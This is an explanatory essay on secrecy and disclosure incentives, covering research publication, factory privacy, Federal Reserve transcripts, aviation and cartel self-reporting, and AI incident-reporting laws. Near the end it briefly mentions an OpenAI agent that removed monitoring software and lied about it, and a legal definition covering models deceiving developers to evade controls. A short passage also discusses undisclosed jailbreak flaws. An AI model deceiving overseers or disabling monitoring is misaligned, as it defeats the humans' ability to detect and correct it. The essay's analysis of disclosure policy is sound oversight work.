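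Most AI research is harder to sort, because a better training method could improve a medical system as well as a weapon. Bostrom's main worry about publishing such research is that it would narrow the gap between developers racing to build very powerful AI. Suppose the leading developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still be three months ahead. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to two months, the same work would put it four months behind. The smaller lead would also make it harder for the developer to accept a safety measure that made its system slower or less capable.

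This argument depends on how the leader uses its lead. Secrecy would not improve safety if the developer spent all nine months making its system more powerful. Bostrom also sees an advantage in a closer race, because it makes one small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

He is much more favourable to openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals and how it makes decisions. Developers soon find out if a system doesn't work, but they get less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders might correct them. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects because it helps society prepare but can also encourage rivals to speed up. His conclusions are tentative and rest on reasoning about incentives, not on data about how developers have behaved.

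### Kantrowitz and the long-term cost of secrecy

Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory. In "The Weapon of Openness", Kantrowitz (1989) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more strength from openness about technology than its enemies do.

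He was mostly concerned with mistakes. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone powerful, but powerful people defend what he called "cherished" errors for the sake of money, politics or prestige. Suppose a general has staked his career on a guidance system that doesn't work. If the research is open, engineers elsewhere can publish objections that he has to answer, but if it's secret, the only people who can object may be the ones who report to him. Secrecy also hurts new ideas, because an inventor whose boss rejects an idea can't look for supporters outside the project.

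Kantrowitz thought this damage would grow. An official who sees a colleague get away with hiding a failure by classifying it learns that the trick is useful and safe. As more officials copy it, the rules against it become harder to enforce. President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to use secrecy to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, a list Kantrowitz regarded as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts.

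He accepted that secrecy could work in an emergency, because corruption takes time to spread. The United States created new scientific organisations at the start of the Second World War, and their recruits might not have tolerated colleagues who used secrecy to get ahead. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed system of secrecy.

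Kantrowitz thought some information should stay secret. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which an enemy might defeat by launching decoys along with its warheads. He would have kept the designs of particular decoys secret, since knowing a design makes the decoy easier to spot. But he wanted open research on how to tell decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the shield was likely to work.

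### Do secret organisations get worse with age?

Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, including himself, start out biased towards openness. A sympathetic reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do good, points out that his essay gives few concrete examples and even fewer sources. As a counterexample, the reviewer says that private companies usually develop products in secret and don't seem to fail the way Kantrowitz says secret government projects do.

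Kantrowitz has a partial answer, because he worried about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. A company that hides a bad design will probably lose customers once the product goes on sale. But customers can't correct mistakes in something the company never sells, such as an AI model it uses only internally.

The reviewer adds that an organisation might stay secret for too long because the benefits of secrecy come early and are easy to see, while the damage builds up slowly. If the organisation later reveals its early successes but keeps its recent failures classified, the public will go on admiring it after it has declined.

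Lewis agrees that secrecy has costs, including worse judgment and more corruption, but doubts that they keep growing. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has worked in secret for decades, and so have many defence contractors. He says a skim of what such bodies did in the 1950s and the 1980s doesn't suggest that they got dramatically worse. He also thinks the early nuclear scientists who held back their results probably gave the Manhattan Project a decisive lead over rival programmes.

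The reviewer replied that Kantrowitz's theory allows for short wartime successes like the Manhattan Project. A better test would be a major success by an organisation with a long history of secrecy. Lewis had offered one possible example: the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis years before academics published it. The technique attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes to a message alter the coded version. This discovery counts against the idea that old secret agencies become incapable of good work, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the NSA was getting better or worse.

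Lewis acknowledges another weakness in his examples. An agency might have become more wasteful while a growing budget kept its results good, or it might have done even better without secrecy. He thinks people who claim that secrecy causes decay bear the burden of proof. That seems a fair reply to the strong claim that decay is inevitable, but it doesn't show that secrecy causes none.

Both men agreed that the main uncertainty is whether the harm from secrecy stays level or grows. Auditors with security clearances could investigate this by comparing secret and open projects of similar difficulty. Suppose secret projects in new organisations went over budget by 10 percentage points more than open ones. If the gap was also 10 points in 30-year-old organisations, Lewis would be right that the harm is steady. If it was 40 points, that would support Kantrowitz. The auditors would have to allow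 for the fact that governments classify their hardest projects and close some of the worst organisations before they reach 30. Declassified records could also show how long known mistakes went uncorrected.

### When being watched makes people hide

In 2012, the management researcher Ethan Bernstein published a study of a Chinese factory that made mobile phones and later data cards. He first placed university students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Their colleagues taught them quicker ways to do the job, but told them to stop using these methods whenever a manager came near. One shortcut let workers apply bar-code stickers at least four times as fast as the official method. Output fell when managers were watching. Workers hid their methods because they expected trouble for breaking the rules, and because hiding an improvement took less effort than explaining it to management.

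Bernstein had planned to test making the lines more visible, but one worker remarked that they could be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line, so he tested her idea instead. The factory had about 16 lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, making nearly the same products. Bernstein chose two lines at random and put curtains around them for five months. Their average output rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while output on the other lines barely changed, from 219 to 218. His estimates that allow for differences between individual lines put the gain at roughly 15 units an hour, or about 7%.

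Workers said the curtains let them fix small problems as they arose, try out ideas before having to explain them, and avoid interruptions. Knowing that a researcher was studying them probably doesn't explain their higher output, because output also rose on the night shift, where workers believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing.

The curtain hid how people worked, but engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers. For serious problems, the workers opened the curtain and asked for help. They could also see one another's methods more easily, because they no longer had to put on a performance for managers.

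The experiment covered only two lines in one factory, where a mistake meant a faulty data card, while a hidden shortcut in a plant that handles uranium could kill someone. Workers in Bernstein's factory also hid less admirable things than a faster way to apply stickers. One student noticed a colleague writing on the line's public board that it had made 240 units in the hour, without looking at the screen that showed the real count.

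### The Federal Reserve's forgotten tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Its members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and future ones after five years.

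In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used this accident to compare how members spoke before and after they knew the public would read their words. Greenspan had warned Congress earlier that year that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". To test for this, the researchers counted words, numbers and interruptions, and used a computer program to identify the topics each member discussed.

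After the change, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. The economy was also changing, which could have affected what members talked about, so the researchers compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Publication should have affected newer members more, because they still had reputations to make.

Publication affected the two main parts of each meeting differently. In the first part, where members discussed the economy and could prepare their remarks, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of publication, because members who expected scrutiny prepared more. In the second part, where members debated what to do about interest rates, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language expressing disagreement. This suggests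 they were less willing to stand out.

The researchers compared the benefit with the harm by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the lost candour. This is reasonable evidence that newer members had more to contribute, but it doesn't show that the committee made better decisions about interest rates.

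Both studies support some privacy for unfinished work, and neither supports hiding the results. The Federal Reserve might have preserved more candour by publishing members' prepared remarks about the economy and keeping the debate private for longer. Another approach is to publish what people say without naming them, as is done with confidential aviation reports.

### Secrecy with written rules at Conjecture

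Like MIRI, the AI company Conjecture keeps some of its research secret. Its published rules for handling hazardous information cover information that could help others build artificial general intelligence sooner, and explicitly exclude information that would merely embarrass the company.

Every project at the company is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know the details of a secret project, and only certain groups may know about a private one. A coordinator, the chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything and helps decide how secret each new project should be. The company reviews the policy with all its staff every quarter.

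Conjecture justifies the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely, but it explains why an honest company might not tell all its staff everything.

The policy keeps secrets shallow, meaning that people can know a secret exists without knowing what it is. Employees may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project, which MIRI's rule forbade, according to Jessica Taylor. They may also tell outsiders that the company has such projects. If someone asks directly, the policy says that employees should admit that they are following rules about hazardous information and explain why.

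But the advice attached to the policy partly undoes this by telling employees that it is usually "easier and safer to avoid implying the existence of infohazards", and that they should talk about other work instead. A listener might then conclude that there was nothing to ask about. Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour count misleading silence as lying, so by their own standard, employees who follow this advice would sometimes be lying.

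The rules also make it much easier to create a secret than to release one. Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Every member of the project and Leahy must agree to move it down to private. If each of ten members has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time. To make a private project public, the company needs the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. It was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy.

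Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, and a deliberate leak means dismissal. If he is the suspect, Alfour judges the case, and the company says only that it may bring in outside reviewers. Employees are also supposed to share secret information by word of mouth where possible. That reduces leaks, but it could leave an investigator with few written records, as when GM employees took no notes at safety meetings. Giving a regulator the right to inspect secret projects, or having each project's secrecy expire on a set date unless someone renewed it, would address some of these problems.

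### Hiding the method without hiding the risk

The best arguments for secrecy are about technical content. Bostrom would hide weapons code but share safety methods, and Kantrowitz would keep a decoy's design secret but open the research behind it. Similarly, a team can often keep secret the details an attacker would need while telling the public that the project exists, what could go wrong and who decides whether it continues.

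Most of the failures in this history would have been easy to disclose on these terms. Without revealing any of its software, Cruise could have said that its taxi dragged a woman 20 feet. Boeing could have told the FAA's training group that MCAS operated at low speeds, and this would not have helped a competitor build an aircraft. The University of Washington could have told Alameda's council when it planned to spray and what was in the mist.

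The distinction is harder to apply when an accurate description of a risk also shows people how to exploit it. Suppose an AI company discovers that wording a request a certain way makes its model ignore all its safeguards. A warning that described the wording to users would also reveal it to attackers. Even a vague warning could help them. Imagine the flaw is in one of 1,000 places, an attacker can check one place a day, and the company needs 60 days to fix it.

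| What the company announces | How attackers respond | Chance that someone finds the flaw before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One attacker searches all 1,000 places | 6% |
| That a serious flaw exists | Ten attackers search separately | 46% |
| Which part of the model has the flaw | One attacker searches the 50 places in that part | 100% |

In this example the company has a good reason to say nothing in public for 60 days, which makes the flaw a deep secret. But the company can immediately tell the people who can fix the flaw, other companies whose models may share it, and a regulator able to check that the danger is real. Lewis favours such selective disclosure, in which people who will use the information well get it before people who won't. After the fix, the company can publish what it found. The regulator should hold the company to the 60-day deadline, because a company that can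 extend its own deadline may never publish.

Some dangers have no fix, so if biologists discovered a simple way to make a common virus deadlier, they might have to keep the method secret indefinitely. The public could still know that the laboratory studies dangerous viruses, who reviews its work and how many findings the reviewers withheld that year. An attacker would learn very little from a yearly total, but the public could notice if it suddenly rose from two to forty.

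A company that wants to avoid embarrassment could claim that all its risks are like this. An independent expert could check the claim by writing a warning that leaves out the method and giving it to a second expert who knows the field but not the finding. If the second expert can't work out the method within a few weeks, the company has little reason to withhold the warning.

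## What gets teams to disclose?

A team may keep quiet about its risks even when it could describe them without revealing anything dangerous, because disclosure could expose it to penalties. Regulators can counter this by encouraging self-reporting, in which people tell an authority about their own errors or violations before it finds them. For this to work, people who report themselves have to fare better than those who get caught.

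### A discount for coming forward

Suppose a regulator fines violators 100 and catches one in five, so a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay 20. If the regulator charges only 19 to any firm that reports itself, a violator does better by reporting. The expected fine for breaking the rule falls by only 1, so hardly any more firms will break it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved this result in general and showed that self-reporting also saves the regulator money.

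Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 200 firms at random, catches about 40 violators and collects 4,000. With the discount, all 200 violators report and pay a total of 3,800. The regulator then inspects a fifth of the other 800 firms, so it makes 160 inspections instead of 200. It also learns about 200 violations instead of 40, which matters most if the damage can still be limited. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, which is easier to clean up if the authorities hear about it early.

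The remaining inspections never find a real violation, because every guilty firm has already confessed. A government looking for savings might therefore cancel them, and firms would soon stop reporting. If inspectors sometimes make mistakes, everyone they punish under this scheme is innocent, which is a reason to be careful about threatening enormous fines for silence.

Real violators often don't confess, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. They think the discount is often too small. Some people underestimate the risk of getting caught or don't realise that they have broken a rule. Others know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. A firm with a 5% chance of being caught expects to lose only 5, so it won't pay 19 to confess. The discount is therefore least effective for teams that are good at hiding violations.

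A violator may also confess to something minor to avoid suspicion of something serious. Kaplow and Shavell therefore propose that regulators keep inspecting firms that report minor violations, though less often than firms that report nothing. Suppose a firm pays 10 for reporting a minor violation, 20 for reporting a serious one, and 100 in total if it is caught lying. The regulator should inspect 20% of the firms that report nothing, 11% of those that report a minor violation, and none that report a serious one. A firm that reports a serious violation as minor then pays 10 at once and has an 11% chance of paying another 90. On average it pays about 20, the same as if it had reported honestly.

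### Making concealment expensive

In that model, a violator can't do anything to avoid detection. In the avoidance model, teams can pay to hide. Hiding costs a team 26.1 in total when the fine is 100, and 49.1 when it is 1,000. Besides the regulator's charge, disclosure can bring other harms, such as protests or lost customers. The table shows what three teams will do if the regulator charges 20 for reporting.

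| Other costs of disclosure | Total cost of reporting | If the fine for hiding is 100 | If the fine for hiding is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Reports | Reports |
| 10 | 30 | Hides | Reports |
| 25 | 45 | Hides | Reports |

The heavier fine gets teams that fear publicity to disclose, as long as only teams that hide have to pay it. But the option to report weakens deterrence somewhat. Without that option, a fine of 1,000 would stop every project worth less than 49.1 to its team, whereas with it the three teams go ahead with projects worth more than 20, 30 and 45. The regulator could restore the deterrence by raising the charge to 49, but the two teams that face other costs would then go back to hiding.

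A regulator of dangerous research might accept this trade, since it can inspect or stop a project it knows about. But teams will still hide their most valuable projects if reporting means an automatic ban.

### Denmark's aviation law

Denmark has tried both keeping aviation safety reports confidential and releasing them. In 1997 its aviation authority had to release the contents of reports from pilots and airlines under the country's freedom-of-information law. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007).

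Air traffic controllers had a similar fear. When two aircraft came too close, the controller responsible often said nothing because of the risk of punishment. The chairman of the controllers' association explained this on prime-time television in 2000, and a parliamentary committee then asked the industry to present its case. In 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law, which took effect that August.

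In Denmark, aviation staff who don't report an incident can be fined, while those who report within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Their employer can still retrain them or take them off duty, but not as a punishment. Officials who reveal a reporter's identity commit an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too. A controller who suspects that a pilot noticed a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it.

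In the first year of Denmark's non-punitive reporting system, reports from air traffic control rose from 15 to 980, according to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information. This increase probably exaggerates the gain in honesty. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, the most serious kind, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned events that controllers hadn't been reporting, many of which the new rules listed for the first time. Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

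Nobody can say how much of the increase came from immunity, because Denmark changed several things at once. Reporting became compulsory and confidential, and the air traffic service created a department of six investigators and recording specialists who told people the outcome of their reports. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because it followed a change in disclosure alone.

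A Dutch case offers similar evidence. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon, an aviation journalist, reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blamed the prosecution for halving the number of incident reports. Dekker and Laursen describe a wider pattern in which reports rise sharply when a reporting system becomes confidential, then fall or stop if courts threaten to expose the people who made them.

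Denmark's success came with some loss of public access. Journalists can no longer obtain individual reports, and the authority publishes anonymous summaries instead. The public gets less detail about each incident but probably learns about more of them, since staff had not reported many incidents even to the authority before.

### Giving the reports to someone else

The American system began after a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. The following year the FAA set up a programme for people to report hazards and mistakes. It failed because the same agency punished pilots for breaking its rules. Pilots' and airlines' organisations also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had helped to collect for an earlier study of near-collisions.

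So in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes NASA as an "honest broker". Its staff could phone the person who filed a report for more details, but then removed anything that identified them. The system averaged about 400 reports a month from the start, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

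Reporters still need protection in case the FAA hears about a violation from somebody else. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rule. The agency may find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years;
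- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can report it safely, but not one who flies through it on purpose to save fuel. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

Under the original, more generous rule, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency thought it hindered enforcement. Pilots' organisations protested, Congress held hearings, and Bond compromised. A review that year found that the aviation community credited the system with significant safety benefits, while the FAA's own answers were largely negative. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since pilots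 wanted to keep their immunity and the FAA wanted its powers back. But the system did produce some concrete results. In 1979, for example, a warning based on its reports prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery in the rain.

The exclusions limit what other fields can learn from aviation. Immunity for honest mistakes does little to weaken deterrence, because people who don't know they are making a mistake aren't considering the fine. Deliberate concealment is different, and neither country offers immunity for gross misconduct. The ten-day window is still relevant to Boeing and Cruise, whose false accounts began as honest errors. A rule that protected anyone who corrected a false statement within ten days would have given both companies a reason to correct their accounts before the mistake became a deception.

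### More reports don't prove more safety

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Cabin crew and drone operators now send reports too, and companies can forward reports from their internal systems electronically, so the roughly 25-fold increase since 1976 doesn't measure changes in American pilots' honesty or safety. Immunity may also encourage people to report when they think the FAA has noticed them, since the receipt can help protect them from a penalty. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true.

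A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a reporting programme for business aviation, and its members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the end of winter weather, better safety and weaker participation as possible explanations. In its review a year later, the foundation said its data can show where risks are concentrated but not how much they have changed.

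Safety can improve without any rise in reports. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol said an independent study had found that air traffic safety across Europe had improved in every respect except incident reporting. Part of the evidence was an audit of how well countries complied with safety requirements, and the audit didn't depend on staff reporting their own errors.

The best evidence that reports made flying safer in Denmark concerns private aircraft that entered runways when they shouldn't have. The authority noticed the problem in its new data and began a campaign in autumn 2002. It also found that most cases were at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign probably caused some of the rise by reminding pilots to report. The later fall looks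 like a real improvement, because people hadn't stopped reporting altogether. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 2002 total. Cameras or radar at the airport would have provided a better check.

### When companies confess

Aviation immunity mainly protects individuals. A company that reports itself has more to lose, since it may face lawsuits from customers as well as a fine. Competition law deals with this by making each company afraid that another will confess first. In 1993 the US Justice Department began granting automatic immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, provided the department hadn't yet begun an investigation.

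Suppose two firms each earn 40 from fixing prices, and each will lose that profit and pay a fine of 100 if caught. If neither confesses, the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them. A firm that confesses first loses only its profit of 40. If both stay silent, each expects to lose 14, a tenth of the combined profit and fine. But if a firm stays silent and its partner confesses, it loses all 140. A firm should therefore confess if it thinks its partner is more than about 21% likely to do so. Each firm knows that the other is doing the same calculation, which makes both more nervous.

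The economist Nathan Miller tested the policy in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of American cases. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so he looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump after the policy change and then fall below their old level, which is what he found. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. Those estimates depend on his model of how cartels behave, but the pattern is hard to explain if leniency only reduced the penalties for price-fixing.

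A company hiding its own dangerous project usually has no partner that could confess first, but its employees could, and whistleblower law is partly meant to help them do so. Two companies that know about the same AI incident are in a position like that of cartel members, because either could disclose it first. The same is true of the Danish pilot and controller.

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, introduced in 1995, a company acting alone can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify.

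*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, examined facilities that used the policy. Regulators inspected these facilities less afterwards, and the facilities complied better and improved their environmental performance. Companies that volunteer may already have been planning to improve, so the discount may not have caused the improvement. But the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average.

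An earlier study by the same researchers, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them. This is what Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts, since a discount is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, found that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the agency's own inspections uncovered more serious ones.

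### British animal research

British scientists who experimented on animals risked violence if their work became known. In 2001 attackers beat Brian Cass, the managing director of the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, outside his home. Three years later activists stole an elderly woman's remains from her grave because her relatives bred guinea pigs for research. Universities and companies became reluctant to say that they used animals at all. Secrecy protected their staff but left the public debate largely to their opponents.

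The danger to people working in animal research fell before the field became more open. A 2005 law created new offences for intimidating companies connected with animal research, and in 2009 courts jailed leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon for up to 11 years. Some researchers had begun to speak out by then, and in 2006 hundreds of people marched in Oxford to support a new animal laboratory. The research sector launched the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in May 2014, with 72 signatories.

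Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to talk to the media and the public, to create opportunities for people to learn about the work, and to report their progress every year. Many now publish the numbers and species of animals they use, and several have put virtual tours of their laboratories online. They can still withhold staff names and commercially sensitive details, so they can be open about the research without giving attackers the information they would need.

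Opinion polls didn't show the feared public backlash. In government surveys by Ipsos MORI in 2014, 2016 and 2018, about two-thirds of people said they could accept animal experiments for medical research where there was no alternative. Because that share stayed stable, there is also little sign that openness won people over. Protests continued too, and since 2021 activists have camped outside a site in Cambridgeshire that breeds beagles for laboratories.

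Opponents of animal research regard the Concordat as public relations. Signatories choose which images and stories to show, and Understanding Animal Research, the group that runs the scheme, exists to explain and defend animal research. Critics also object to section 24 of the 1986 law on animal experiments, which makes it a crime for officials to release information that researchers gave them in confidence. An independent body that picked which laboratories to visit and published what it saw would answer much of this criticism.

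The history suggests that protection from violence made openness possible, though not that protection alone was enough. This situation also differs from one where a team fears a regulator. The state could jail people who attacked scientists without giving up any control over the experiments, which already needed licences. But a city council's power to ban an experiment is legitimate, so removing that threat would also remove oversight.

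### What the AI laws reward

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table shows their main terms and their status in December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | A safety incident, defined much as in California | A serious incident, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
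| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
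| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

All three penalize failing to report, and none offers a fixed reduction in penalties for reporting. The lack of a reduction matters less than it would in price-fixing, because an AI accident isn't always a violation. A company may owe no fine for what its model did, only for failing to report it. But California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and an engineer's honest account of an incident might show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The company's lawyer would then have a reason to argue that the incident fell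 just below the reporting threshold.

The size of the fines also matters. If California had a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected fine would be $100,000, which is trivial for a company that earns billions and fears bad publicity. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, so the same chance of detection would make the expected fine as much as €60 million. The EU fine is therefore much more likely to persuade a company to report, if regulators are willing to impose it.

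Teams risk less by disclosing when their reports stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymous summaries every year from 2027. EU officials must also protect confidential information they receive. Anonymity will be harder to provide than it was in Denmark, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers may guess which company a summary describes.

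High reporting thresholds leave out most of the kinds of events that aviation systems collect. The OpenAI agent that removed monitoring software in October and lied about it would count as an incident in California only if its behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A law could add a second channel for near misses, run by a body that can't punish anyone, like the one NASA runs for pilots. Engineers might use it even when their company had decided an event wasn't serious enough to report.

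Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Audits make a company more willing to report an incident, because an auditor might otherwise find it. This works only if the auditor can look beyond the documents the company chooses to provide. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary, so it has no penalty for concealment to reduce when a company confesses.

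To reward reporting, lawmakers could promise not to fine a company for an inadvertent violation that it reported on time and fixed, and raise the fine for concealment well above $1 million. Some companies might then take less care, knowing they could avoid a fine by reporting. The American aviation rule limits this risk by refusing protection to anyone found to have committed a violation in the past five years, and an AI law could set a similar limit.
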